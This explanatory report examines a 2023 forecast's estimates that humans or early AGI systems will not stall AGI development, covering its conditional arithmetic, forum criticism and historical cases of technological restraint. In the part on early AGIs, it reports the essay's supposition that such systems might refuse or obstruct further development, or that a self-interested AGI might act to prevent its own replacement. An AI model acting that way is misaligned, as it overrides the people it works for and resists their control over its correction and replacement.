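# How likely humans or early AGI systems are to stall the development of AGI

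## What are the estimates, and what reasons were given for them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and forecasts of when they will succeed usually depend on technical matters such as algorithms, chips and electricity. But people who see AGI coming may also take political action to slow or stop its development. The first AGI systems might do something similar, by refusing to help build more capable ones or by advising people against it.

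Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave the best-known explicit estimates for both possibilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They guessed a 70% chance that humans will not stall AGI and a 90% chance that early AGIs will not. They reasoned that AGI would be good for the economy and for the way people live.

Definitions of AGI vary. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for this with the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. Both definitions leave out physical work, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises Hassabis's wording for this. Allyn-Feuer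 and Sanders include physical work, so their forecast is for something harder to reach than AGI in the usual sense.

Existential risk and alignment come up in nearly every argument for slowing AGI down. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Many who worry about existential risk from AGI do so because they doubt that its makers will solve alignment in time.

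The 70% and the 90% are subjective probabilities, which is to say numbers for how confident somebody is that an event will happen. A subjective probability can rest on a count of past cases, but it need not, and nobody has past cases of AGI to count. They are also conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, and it allows a forecaster to build up the probability of a long chain of events one link at a time:

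P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 60% chance that researchers will invent suitable algorithms by 2043. Given such algorithms, they estimate a 40% chance of a fast enough way to train AGIs. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. They continue in this way through ten events.

### A forecast with ten conditions

The forecast was entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on either of two questions. The first was how likely AGI is to arrive by January 1, 2043. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system would be, if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges' own estimates, disclosed in advance, ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second.

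Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the first question with an estimate of 0.4%. Their entry is dated June 6, 2023 on the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page. It did not win. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions for six prizes and said that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one entry.

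At the time, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had placed highly in several forecasting competitions. They list their expertise as computational biology, semiconductors and AI. Their estimates about governments are therefore outside their fields, though Sanders's forecasting record is some reason to trust them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a high bar for AGI. They use the contest's definition, which is AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less", and call this transformative AGI. They take it to mean systems that already exist and work at scale by the deadline. They translate "roughly human cost" into $25 an hour, including computation, a share of the cost of training and, where a job needs one, a robot body. Under this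 definition, an AGI as intelligent as a person, which holds conversations, advises governments and writes best-selling books, would still not count if it needed very large amounts of computation to run.

The height of the bar for transformative AGI matters a good deal for stalling because it implies a period, perhaps of years, when expensive AGI exists but transformative AGI does not. During that period, governments can see what is coming, and early AGI systems can act or give advice.

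The ten events follow, each with its probability and, in condensed form, the consideration that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put beside it.

| | Event | Probability by 2043, given the earlier events | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody knows how to do it, but progress is promising |
| 2 | They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years and depend on sequential feedback |
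| 3 | The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Computers are far less efficient than brains, and hardware improves slowly |
| 4 | Industry invents and scales cheap, capable robots | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades, but the trend is positive |
| 5 | Industry massively scales production of chips and power | 46% | The amount that AGI will need is very uncertain |
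| **6** | **Human regulation does not derail progress** | **70%** | **Fear for jobs, unrest and national security will move governments to act** |
| **7** | **AI-caused delay does not derail progress** | **90%** | **An expensive superintelligent AGI may itself warn people to slow down** |
| 8 | War does not derail progress | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and AGI itself raises the odds of war |
| 9 | Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | The risk of engineered pandemics will rise |
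| 10 | A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | Such depressions come perhaps once in 200 years |
| | All ten | 0.4% | |

The two stall events come sixth and seventh, after five technical achievements and before three kinds of disaster. Because of this order, the 70% applies to a world already on a technical path to transformative AGI, where, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders picture it, computers can think and talk and are getting cheaper fast. They expect the odds of regulation to "rise massively" in such a world, and they list regulation among the risks they rate higher because of this condition. The remaining 30% is therefore not an estimate of how likely governments are to halt AI development whether or not AGI is near.

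The 90% also assumes that humans have not already stalled AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that a different order might make more sense in a few places. They then multiply all ten figures together, which drew much criticism, mostly about the small final product. The two stall figures are worth considering separately.

### Element 6

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue for both figures in one short part of the essay, Element 6, titled "Humans, and AGIs, don't purposely slow AI progress after seeing its trajectory". Most of it is reasons to expect a slowdown.

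Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin with civilisations that failed to invent things within their reach, such as the wheel in Mesoamerica, phonetic alphabets in China and iced drinks in Europe. The more relevant cases are technologies that people invented but did not deploy, or did not deploy to their potential, because of safety concerns, cultural taboos or chance. Their examples, with the periods when each was held back, are biological weapons (since about the 1940s), nuclear power (since the 1970s), human cloning (since the 1990s), genetic tests sold directly to American consumers (2013 to 2017) and editing of the human germline, which makes genetic changes that descendants inherit (since about 2017). They also draw an analogy with oil. Venezuela, Canada and Libya are among the ten countries with the most oil, but relative to their reserves they produce less than half as much as the leading producers,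 which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to political decisions and instability.

The list shows that societies can leave a valuable technology unused. But we can't estimate from it how often they do, because it leaves out the technologies that people feared and deployed anyway. The restraint also lasted much longer in some cases than in others. By the essay's dates, the American restriction on genetic testing was over in four years.

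Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then give signs that AI might join the list. In 2023 the press was already covering existential risk from AI, along with more immediate worries about personal safety, jobs, social justice and what people would owe to an AGI. Some groups had accepted limits on AI even though these slowed progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention bans on facial recognition and armed robots, and the practice of keeping some information private, such as the contest's instruction not to publish potentially harmful essays. They cite Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had argued that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, as a campaigner for AI civil rights, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as a campaigner for AI ethics. Governments were discussing regulation, and countries were in dispute over semiconductors and 5G equipment.

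None of this had stopped AGI development, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that the subject was already prominent when AGI was still, by their estimate, far away. They argue that as AGI came closer, governments, companies and society at large might take measures strong enough to slow or halt progress, and they give three motives for doing so.

The first reason AGI might be stalled is concern about existential risk. The contest's judges put the chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, at between 5% and 50%. If society as a whole came to believe the same, it might act to stop or slow AGI. The strength of this argument depends on whether the opinion of a small panel of specialists spreads to voters and officials.

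A second motive is ethical concern for the AGIs themselves. At present an owner may copy, alter or delete an AI system and keep all the profit it makes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that this arrangement may lose general acceptance as human morality changes. If people regarded an AGI as a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count, it could not serve as free labour, which would remove much of the commercial case for building more AGIs.

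The third motive, which they call less enlightened, is rivalry. The supply chain for AGI is global and runs from neon gas through the tools of chip factories to software. If one country or bloc is ahead, its rivals may refuse to let it proceed because they know how powerful AGI could be. Unlike the first two motives, this one requires only an objection to someone else having AGI first, so a rival might well continue its own programme while obstructing the leader's.

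A fourth motive appears only in the essay's summary table, beside the 70%. People who feel that their jobs and futures are unsafe may become anxious and restless, and governments may respond to the unrest. Of the four motives, this seems the most familiar from ordinary politics, since it doesn't require belief in human extinction or sympathy for machines. Oddly, Element 6 mentions job security only in passing.

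Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say less about early AGIs. They suggest that these systems might slow further progress directly or advise humans to do so. An AGI more intelligent than people might foresee that further development would lead to catastrophe for "both us and it", in the words of their summary table. Alternatively, a self-interested AGI might see the next generation as an existential risk to itself, much as some people see AGI as an existential risk to them, and try to prevent its own replacement.

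After giving these reasons for a slowdown, they warn that even a small delay could be decisive with so little time before 2043. They still think humans and early AGIs will most likely not stall the technology, because of "its potential salutary impact on the economy and human lifestyles". In the next sentence, they give their 70% and 90% estimates, which they introduce with "We guess".

The authors give no further justification for the stall figures, which they openly and accurately call guesses. They cite no forecast, survey or model, and they do not explain why they chose 70% rather than 50% or 85%. They support their other estimates much more fully. For war, for example, they compile several tables of outside forecasts, discuss the military balance around Taiwan and explain each adjustment.

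The one reason they give also applies more clearly to humans than to AGIs. Governments and electorates would share in the expected gains in income or health, so they have a clear reason to support development. A benefit to human lifestyles gives an AGI a reason to support further development only if the AGI cares about human welfare or does what people ask, which is what alignment is supposed to secure. The figure for AGIs is still the higher of the two, and the authors do not say why. A possible explanation, which is not theirs, is that an AI system would need the means to stop a large industry as well as the motive, whereas governments already have the means.

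### Why regulation can be likely and a stall unlikely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders appear to contradict themselves. Next to the 70% in the essay's summary table, they write "We expect governments to act," but in Element 6 they write that humans will most likely not stall AGI.

The two statements are compatible if acting and stalling are separate events, and the rest of the essay indicates that its authors see them that way. The essay estimates a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world on course for transformative AGI, and about a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war causes a miss, so the table lists a 70% chance of avoiding one. The essay treats depressions the same way, with a 10% chance that one occurs and a 50% chance that it causes enough delay. In both cases, the figure in the table is the chance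 of avoiding a delay past the deadline, not the chance of avoiding the event itself.

For regulation they skip the two steps and give only the result, but the same structure applies:

P(human stall) = P(governments act) × P(the action delays AGI past 2043, given that they act)

The left-hand side is 30%. If government action were 90% likely, the second factor on the right would have to be one third, and if it were 50% likely, 60%. These splits are only illustrations, as the paper gives none. A government can require safety tests, tax the profits of automation, restrict certain uses or protect certain jobs, and transformative AGI may still arrive before 2043. Evidence that governments are regulating AI therefore affects the estimate of the first factor but may barely change the second.

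The same essay also gives estimates for 2100, in which the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation rises from 70% to 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that, with decades to spare, even a long interruption could end in time for transformative AGI to be developed by the end of the century. They do not assume that governments will lose interest in regulating AI.

The 70% estimate is still in some tension with the idea that governments are nearly certain to act. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe that if transformative AGI comes by 2043, it will more likely than not come in the last five years of the period, so a delay of two or three years would often be enough to miss the date. If governments are nearly certain to act, the 70% can be right only if most of their actions cause very little delay. The economic argument could support this, because a government that wants the benefits of AGI has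 a reason to regulate lightly, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't draw that conclusion themselves.

### Stalls and pauses

The essay uses "stall", "slow", "halt", "delay" and "derail" more or less interchangeably. The terms need fixed meanings from here on because the difference between acting and stalling is important.

A **stall** is a deliberate slowdown or halt that delays AGI past the date named in a forecast. The 70% and 90% estimates are about transformative AGI, and their date is January 1, 2043. A **pause** is a temporary stop by a company or a government. Suppose that governments stop all large training runs for two years, beginning in 2030. This pause is a stall if it delays transformative AGI from 2042 to 2044, but not if the delay is from 2035 to 2037.

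The word "deliberate" follows Element 6, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss purposely slowing progress. It excludes incidental war damage to chip factories and the effects of a pandemic or a depression. The essay's headings don't match this distinction exactly, because rivalry over the supply chain is discussed under Element 6, while attacks on AGI developers, including economic ones, are discussed under war. Here an embargo or attack intended to stop somebody's AGI programme counts as deliberate, whichever heading it might come under in the essay.

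A **human stall** is a stall that people decide on. This is broader than "human regulation", the summary table's phrase, since companies acting together or a foreign power cutting off supplies could also cause a stall. An **AI stall** is a stall that AI systems cause by refusing to do further development work, obstructing it or advising against it. These systems are **early AGI**, the first systems at or near the AGI level, before cheaper or more capable ones exist. A **successor** is a more capable system that an existing AI system helps to build or turns itself into.

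In this report, a stall counts as human if people order a halt after an AI system causes an accident, breaks out of a test environment or attacks a computer network, because people made the decision and the system was not trying to bring about a halt. If development stops because people follow an AI system's advice to stop, the stall counts as an AI stall. This follows Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who count a warning from an AGI as an AI-caused delay even though people would have to heed it.

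## How do the deadline and the conditions change the number?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply two separate estimates, a 70% chance that humans don't stall transformative AGI and a 90% chance that early AGIs don't, to get a 63% chance that neither does. That leaves a 37% chance of a stall. Human stalls account for 30 of those 37 points. AI stalls account for only 7, because they can occur only in the 70% of cases where humans haven't already stalled AGI, and 10% of 70% is 7%.

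### When the two stalls overlap

The total is 37% only if the 10% is conditional on no human stall. The essay presents it that way, but the condition is hard to apply to one of its examples, in which an expensive, superintelligent AGI warns people to slow down. A reader commenting on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post asked why this would not count as regulation. If an AGI persuades people to stop, governments will presumably be the ones to halt development, and the reader could see no other route short of an AI takeover.

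If 30% and 10% are the right overall probabilities, the total is between 30% and 40%, depending on how much the two kinds of stall overlap. The total is 30% if every AI stall works by persuasion and the 30% already includes the halts that governments would order on an AI system's advice. It is 40% if the two kinds never overlap and the 10% is a share of all cases.

Some overlap seems likely because the same events could prompt both kinds of stall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that clear warning signs of danger appear in half of all cases. The chance of a human stall is 50% with warning signs and 10% without them, and the chance of an AI stall is 18% with them and 2% without. Suppose also that the two kinds of stall are independent within each group. The averages are still 30% and 10%, but the chance of at least one stall is now about 35%, because AI systems would often object to further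 development in worlds where people had already stopped it.

Removing the stall figures raises the essay's probability of transformative AGI by 2043 only from 0.40% to 0.63%. Changing its estimate of the chance that computation becomes cheap enough from 16% to 100% would instead raise the result to 2.5%. The stall figures matter much more to someone who is optimistic about the technology. If the chance of success would otherwise be 80%, a 37% chance of a stall cuts it to about 50%.

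### Converting the figures to other deadlines

Both estimates cover a period of about 20 years, from the middle of 2023 to the start of 2043. A hazard rate gives a way to convert them to shorter periods. It is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is:

P(no stall in n years) = (1 − h)^n

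A 30% chance that humans stall AGI development within 20 years is equivalent to a chance of about 1.8% a year, assuming the chance is the same every year. At that rate, the chance of a stall is 16% over ten years and 8.5% over five.

| | Over 20 years | Constant hazard rate | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stall | 30% | 1.8% a year | 16% | 8.5% |
| AI stall, if no human stall | 10% | 0.5% a year | 5% | 2.6% |
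| Either | 37% | 2.3% a year | 21% | 11% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a constant annual risk for some of the other disasters. For example, they put the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year and extrapolate this to about 10% over 20 years. They don't do this for stalling, so the rates in the table are conversions of their figures, not their own estimates.

The figure also falls as time passes. In October 2026, a little over 16 years remain before the deadline. If no stall has begun by then, a hazard rate of 1.8% a year gives a 25% chance of a human stall by 2043.

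Many forecasters now expect important milestones much sooner than 2043. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AGI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone is well short of transformative AGI, but a constant hazard rate of 1.8% would give only about a 3% chance of a human stall before mid-2028.

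Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who think AGI is five to ten years away to lower their odds of derailment. There are two reasons to do so. First, the hazard rate applies over fewer years, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong. Second, an earlier arrival leaves more slack, meaning the time between the date when AGI would otherwise arrive and the deadline. If transformative AGI is on course for 2033 and the deadline remains 2043, a stall has to last ten years for AGI to miss the deadline.

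The authors brought up slack when a commenter on the forum questioned their figures for war and other disasters. They said they probably gave higher odds of delay than the commenter because they thought transformative AGI was hard to build and so would come late in the period, if at all. If it were easy to build and came early, such events would be much less likely to derail it. Another commenter, who expected faster progress, thought only something like a full nuclear exchange could cause a long enough delay.

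The 70% therefore reflects both the essay's view of political behaviour and its pessimism about the technology. Someone who expects transformative AGI in the early 2030s cannot simply use the 70%, even if they completely agree with the essay about governments.

The essay's figures for 2100 show how much extra time before the deadline matters. It gives a 90% chance of avoiding a human stall and a 95% chance of avoiding an AI stall, so the chance of either is only 14.5%. A constant hazard rate would instead make a stall more likely as the deadline moves later. At 1.8% a year, the chance of a human stall over the 77 years to 2100 would be about 75%, against the essay's 10%. The hazard rate counts every stall as permanent, whereas the essay allows for halts that end in time. Converting the essay's estimates to an annual rate is therefore reasonable for a short period that ends about when AGI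 is due, but poor for a long one.

### Why the risk may rise as AGI approaches

A constant hazard rate also assumes that governments were as likely to halt AGI development in 2024 as they will be in the year before transformative AGI arrives. This is hard to believe, because all the motives that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list get stronger as AI improves. Workers have more to fear from a system that can do their jobs, and rival countries have more reason to obstruct the leading country as its lead becomes more valuable. Existential risk and the moral status of AI systems also become easier to take seriously.

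If the hazard depends on how capable AI is rather than on the date, a shorter timeline mostly removes low-risk years. Suppose the hazard of a human stall is 0.5% a year at first and 5.5% a year in the last five years before transformative AGI. Over 20 years, the chance of a stall is again 30%. If transformative AGI is due in ten years instead, the five high-risk years remain and the chance is 26%. If it is due in five years, the chance is 25%. The constant rate gave 16% for ten years and 8.5% for five.

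But fast progress might also shorten the dangerous stage. If people have only two years of unmistakable warning, and the yearly rates stay the same, the chance of a stall falls to 14% on a ten-year timeline and 12% on a five-year one. Governments usually need time to agree on a law and build the means to enforce it, so a short warning would favour continued development. A sudden jump in capability might frighten them more than a gradual one, though, which would raise the yearly rate. The essay has no estimate of how steeply the hazard rises, and these inputs are only illustrations, but they show that halving the time to AGI need not halve the chance of a stall.

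The constant rate is wrong for an AI stall, because no early AGI existed in 2023 and the hazard that year was zero. It stays at zero until a system exists that can refuse, obstruct or advise with some effect, so all of the 10% has to come after that point. The chance of a stall therefore depends on how long early AGI exists before transformative AGI does. In the forum discussion, the authors said they expected this gap to last "quite some time". If it lasts five years, a 10% chance of an AI stall implies a hazard of about 2% a year within the gap. At the same rate, a one-year gap gives a chance of only about 2%, whether that year is 2029 or 2041.

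### A human stall in two steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 30% for war in two steps (40% × 75%) but guessed the 30% for regulation directly. Splitting the regulation figure into the chance that governments act and the chance that their action causes enough delay makes it easier to see what someone must believe to accept it.

The first step needs a strict definition. The authors explained on the forum that they forecast only the most severe wars, pandemics and depressions, and assume that a good fraction of even these would not delay AGI past 2043. The equivalent for regulation would be something like a binding restriction on training the most capable systems, imposed in the countries that lead in AI, rather than a requirement to label AI-generated pictures.

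The second step compares the length of the delay with the time between AGI's expected arrival and the deadline. The authors reasoned in much this way about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the most advanced AI chips. Without TSMC, chip designers would have to secure capacity at another manufacturer, adapt their designs, fix early production faults and wait for new factories. The authors thought this would take a few years. If transformative AGI was likely to arrive in the last five or ten years before the 2043 deadline, such a delay might have an even chance of pushing it past that date.

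The same calculation for regulation needs an assumption about when transformative AGI would otherwise arrive. Among the worlds where it would arrive before the deadline, the calculation assumes that it arrives in the last five years in 60% and in the ten years before that in 40%. This fits the essay's view that a late arrival is more likely than not. If the dates are spread evenly within each period, a two-year delay pushes arrival past the deadline in 24% of these worlds, a five-year delay in 60% and a ten-year delay in 80%. The table multiplies these percentages by three possible chances of serious government action.

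| Chance of serious action | Each action costs 2 years | Each action costs 5 years | Each action costs 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| 75% | 18% | 45% | 60% |

All these inputs are made up, and a different spread of arrival dates would change the results. The essay's 30% is in the middle of the table, where governments have an even chance of acting and their action delays AGI by five years. If they are 75% likely to act but the delay is only two years, the chance of a human stall falls to 18%. The length of the delay matters at least as much as the chance of action, so the result depends heavily on whether governments could keep a halt in place for years.

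The earlier AGI is due, the longer a halt must last to push it past the deadline. Suppose that transformative AGI is on course to arrive between 2030 and 2036, with all dates equally likely, and that the deadline is still 2043. A delay of two or five years would never push arrival past the deadline, and a ten-year delay would do so half the time. With an even chance of action, the probability of a human stall is therefore 25% if every halt lasts ten years and zero if every halt lasts five.

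### What the 70% is conditional on

Commenters on the forum mostly criticized the technical estimates, but one argued that the 70% was too low given the essay's own conditions. Heavy regulation would slow progress on both algorithms and hardware, so if researchers and industry have achieved all five technical steps, heavy regulation probably did not happen.

The argument is sound if the condition means that the technical steps have actually succeeded. Suppose that heavy regulation is 30% likely to begin with and makes technical success one fifth as likely as it would otherwise be. Among the worlds where the technology succeeds, the share with heavy regulation is:

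(0.30 × 0.2) / (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 8%

The entry in the essay's table would then have to be about 92% instead of 70%.

The same commenter also found a problem with timing. The essay gives the five technical steps together about a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, so if they do succeed by then, it will very likely be only just before the deadline. That leaves hardly any time for a derailment afterwards, yet the essay gives a 62% chance of at least one of the five kinds. The commenter suspected that the authors were switching between chronological and logical order.

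The authors replied that derailments do not come after the technical steps, because once all five steps have succeeded, transformative AGI exists and there is nothing left to derail. They restated the calculation in two parts: the probability of developing transformative AGI if no derailment occurs, and the probability of a derailment in a world that would otherwise develop it. On this account, a human stall in 2030 can count as a derailment even though it prevents the technical steps from being completed.

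This reply answers both objections as far as stalling is concerned. The question is now how likely people are to stop something that would otherwise succeed, so success is no longer evidence that they left it alone. The commenter accepted the clarification and, on further thought, no longer necessarily disagreed with the 70%. They said they would usually leave regulation out of such a forecast anyway, because in discussions of AI risk they wanted to describe what would happen if nobody did anything about the risk. A forecast with that purpose should exclude human stalls, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive should include them.

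The clarification creates a different risk, that of counting the same obstacle twice. Another commenter had read the 60% for algorithms as the overall chance that the work would succeed, allowing for the usual troubles of complicated projects, and guessed that the earlier figures must assume that "nothing weird happens in the world". The authors confirmed the guess and admitted that they had not taken the time to explain this fully. If the technical estimates included any doubt about politics, that doubt would lower the final result twice, though it would not by itself make the 70% wrong.

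Conditions can also be hard to imagine. A third commenter thought that the essay's chance of a severe depression was too close to the historical rate, since a world nearing transformative AGI would already have AI doing a lot of useful work. The authors agreed that such a world would look wildly different and that precedent might be a poor guide to it. It is less clear which way to adjust the estimate for regulation, because more capable AI gives people more reason to fear it but also more income to lose by stopping it.

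The commenter who had questioned the 70% also pointed out that the essay gives probabilities to five kinds of event that could push the world off course, but none to events that could push it back on. The commenter suggested three such events: an international race to AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligent AGI, and a surge of investment. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raises the essay's final result from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%. The authors replied that they had not explicitly allowed for such scenarios and that it would be very reasonable to do so.

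These additions don't change the arithmetic behind the 37%, but two of the three could change its inputs. Governments in a race would be less willing to halt development. An AGI clever enough to give a persuasive warning might instead be put to work on the next generation, which would bring transformative AGI closer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do expect early AGI to speed up progress in their technical estimates, but the 90% covers only the chance of avoiding delay.

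### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several commenters dismissed the whole forecast as an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster commits this fallacy by splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a tiny one. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 70% give less than 3%, so listing enough stages can make nearly anything look improbable.

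Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid even if the stages influence one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the success of the stages before it. In practice, people tend to adjust too little for those earlier successes. If the early stages have succeeded against expectation, the world is probably more favourable than people had thought, so the later stages should be given higher probabilities than they would get on their own. People also overlook alternative routes, so a stage they call necessary turns out to be avoidable.

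Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small. In their defense, they say that they kept the stages general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that their conditional estimates differ from the ones they would give without conditions.

The fallacy may well affect the 0.4%, because multiplying the probabilities of five technical steps that influence one another gives about 1% before any derailment is counted. It can do little to the stall figures, because there are only two of them and an error about their overlap can only move the total between 30% and 40%. The 70% could still be a bad guess, but it was never split into stages, so multiplication cannot have shrunk it.

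Trying to improve on that guess can bring the fallacy back in either direction. Suppose an analyst treats the four motives for a human stall as separate hazards and gives development a 90% chance of surviving each. The chance of no stall is then 66%, and adding more motives makes a stall look more likely. Suppose the analyst instead lists what a successful halt requires: leading governments agree to it, they enforce it, other countries don't take over the work, and the halt lasts long enough. At 70% each, the chance of a stall is 24%, and adding more requirements makes it look less likely.

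One commenter recommended grouping war, recession, regulation and the rest together and estimating the chance that at least one halts progress. The authors doubted this would help much, since anyone estimating the group would still start by looking at its members. The two-step method is a compromise for human stalls. It has few enough stages to limit the fallacy, and past cases can inform both steps by showing how often societies have restricted a valuable technology and how long the restrictions lasted.

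## How often have societies held back a valuable technology?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If governments had halted three out of ten technologies comparable to AGI, 30% would be a sensible first guess at the chance that they halt AGI. A forecaster would then adjust that guess for whatever is unusual about AGI. The five examples from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave out the cases where nobody held back. Even with those added, the base rate depends on which cases the forecaster considers comparable.

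### A worked example: nuclear weapons

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of technological restraint, Matthijs Maas reports that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts writes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that about ten countries now have nuclear weapons. If each programme belonged to a different country, 21 to 28 of them ended without a lasting arsenal, which gives a base rate of restraint of roughly 70% (21/31 to 28/38).

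A narrower set gives a very different answer. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all built nuclear weapons and all still have them, so the base rate among these powers is 0/5. Five cases are too few to justify a forecast of exactly zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each outcome:

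P(restraint next time) = (cases of restraint + 1) / (all cases + 2) = 1/7 ≈ 14%

The same correction barely changes the 70%. A forecaster can therefore start from 14% or from 70% without disputing a single historical fact.

The great powers seem the better comparison for a human stall. Most of the countries that gave up their programmes were not in the lead, and other countries had nuclear weapons anyway. A stall requires every developer able to reach AGI before the deadline to hold back or be stopped. Suppose there are five such developers and each has a 70% chance of giving up. The chance that all five give up is 17% (0.7⁵) if they decide independently, but 70% if they decide together, for example through a treaty that all of them keep or all of them reject. So even the generous base rate supports a high chance of a stall only if the developers' decisions are closely linked.

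Rivals' influence on each other can also work against restraint. The Soviet Union built its bomb largely because the United States had one, and each later programme gave another country a reason to start. The five powers' decisions to build are therefore not really five separate pieces of evidence.

### The five technologies on the 2023 list

**Biological weapons.** The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. No country openly has such a programme today, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and went on developing the weapons in secret, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention has no system of inspections, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI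 Risks* (2026) cites it as an example of how hard verification can be.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders date the restraint from about the 1940s, which is roughly right for use in war but much too early for development. This matters for AGI because a secret programme could succeed even if its owner never meant to use the result openly. It is also unclear how much anyone gave up by holding back. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists these weapons among technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics, but adds that they may just not be useful. A disease can spread back to the side that releases it, and a country with nuclear weapons already has a deterrent.

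The loss from resisting nuclear power was much larger. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that in some countries this resistance has a net cost of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year and causes thousands or tens of thousands of extra deaths a year. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s.

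Construction of nuclear plants in the United States slowed drastically, though no law banned it. Regulators kept adding safety requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports a tenfold increase in American construction costs. Heninger writes that the country built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, but admits in a footnote that this is not quite fair. Construction began on one plant in 1978, and another, started in 2013, was completed in 2023. A third plant, begun in 1973, was completed in 2016.

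The high costs then helped keep nuclear power expensive. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, and early nuclear plants followed this pattern. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants being built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to cut costs. Something similar could happen to AGI if limits on deployment deprived developers of income and experience, although AI Impacts is very uncertain how much the development of dangerous AI depends on deployment.

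Restraint on nuclear power was never worldwide. Italy banned it and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France relied on it heavily. In the United States, a restraint that lasted for decades is now weakening, in part because rich buyers urgently want power for AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the government is fast-tracking nuclear development to power data centres, and Jamison (2026), in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, describes some of the largest technology companies as suddenly embracing nuclear power.

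**Human cloning.** After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many governments banned the cloning of people. No binding global treaty or US federal law bans it, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Countries that otherwise compete have held back for nearly 30 years. Grace finds this notable because cloning and genetic modification might make a country more competitive. But the temptation has been weak, since any such advantage would take a generation to appear and few people want a clone.

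**Consumer genetic tests.** In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told 23andMe to stop marketing its genetic health reports because the company had not shown that they were accurate enough. In 2017 the FDA began to allow reports on the risk of particular diseases. In between, 23andMe kept selling ancestry tests, and doctors could still order genetic tests for their patients. In the terms used for AGI, this was a pause and far short of a stall, because one regulator temporarily limited one way of selling the technology while the technology continued to improve.

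**Human germline editing.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders date this restraint from about 2017, although a European treaty had prohibited the practice 20 years earlier. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other countries did not respond by starting programmes of their own. Again, societies gave up little in the short term, because many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

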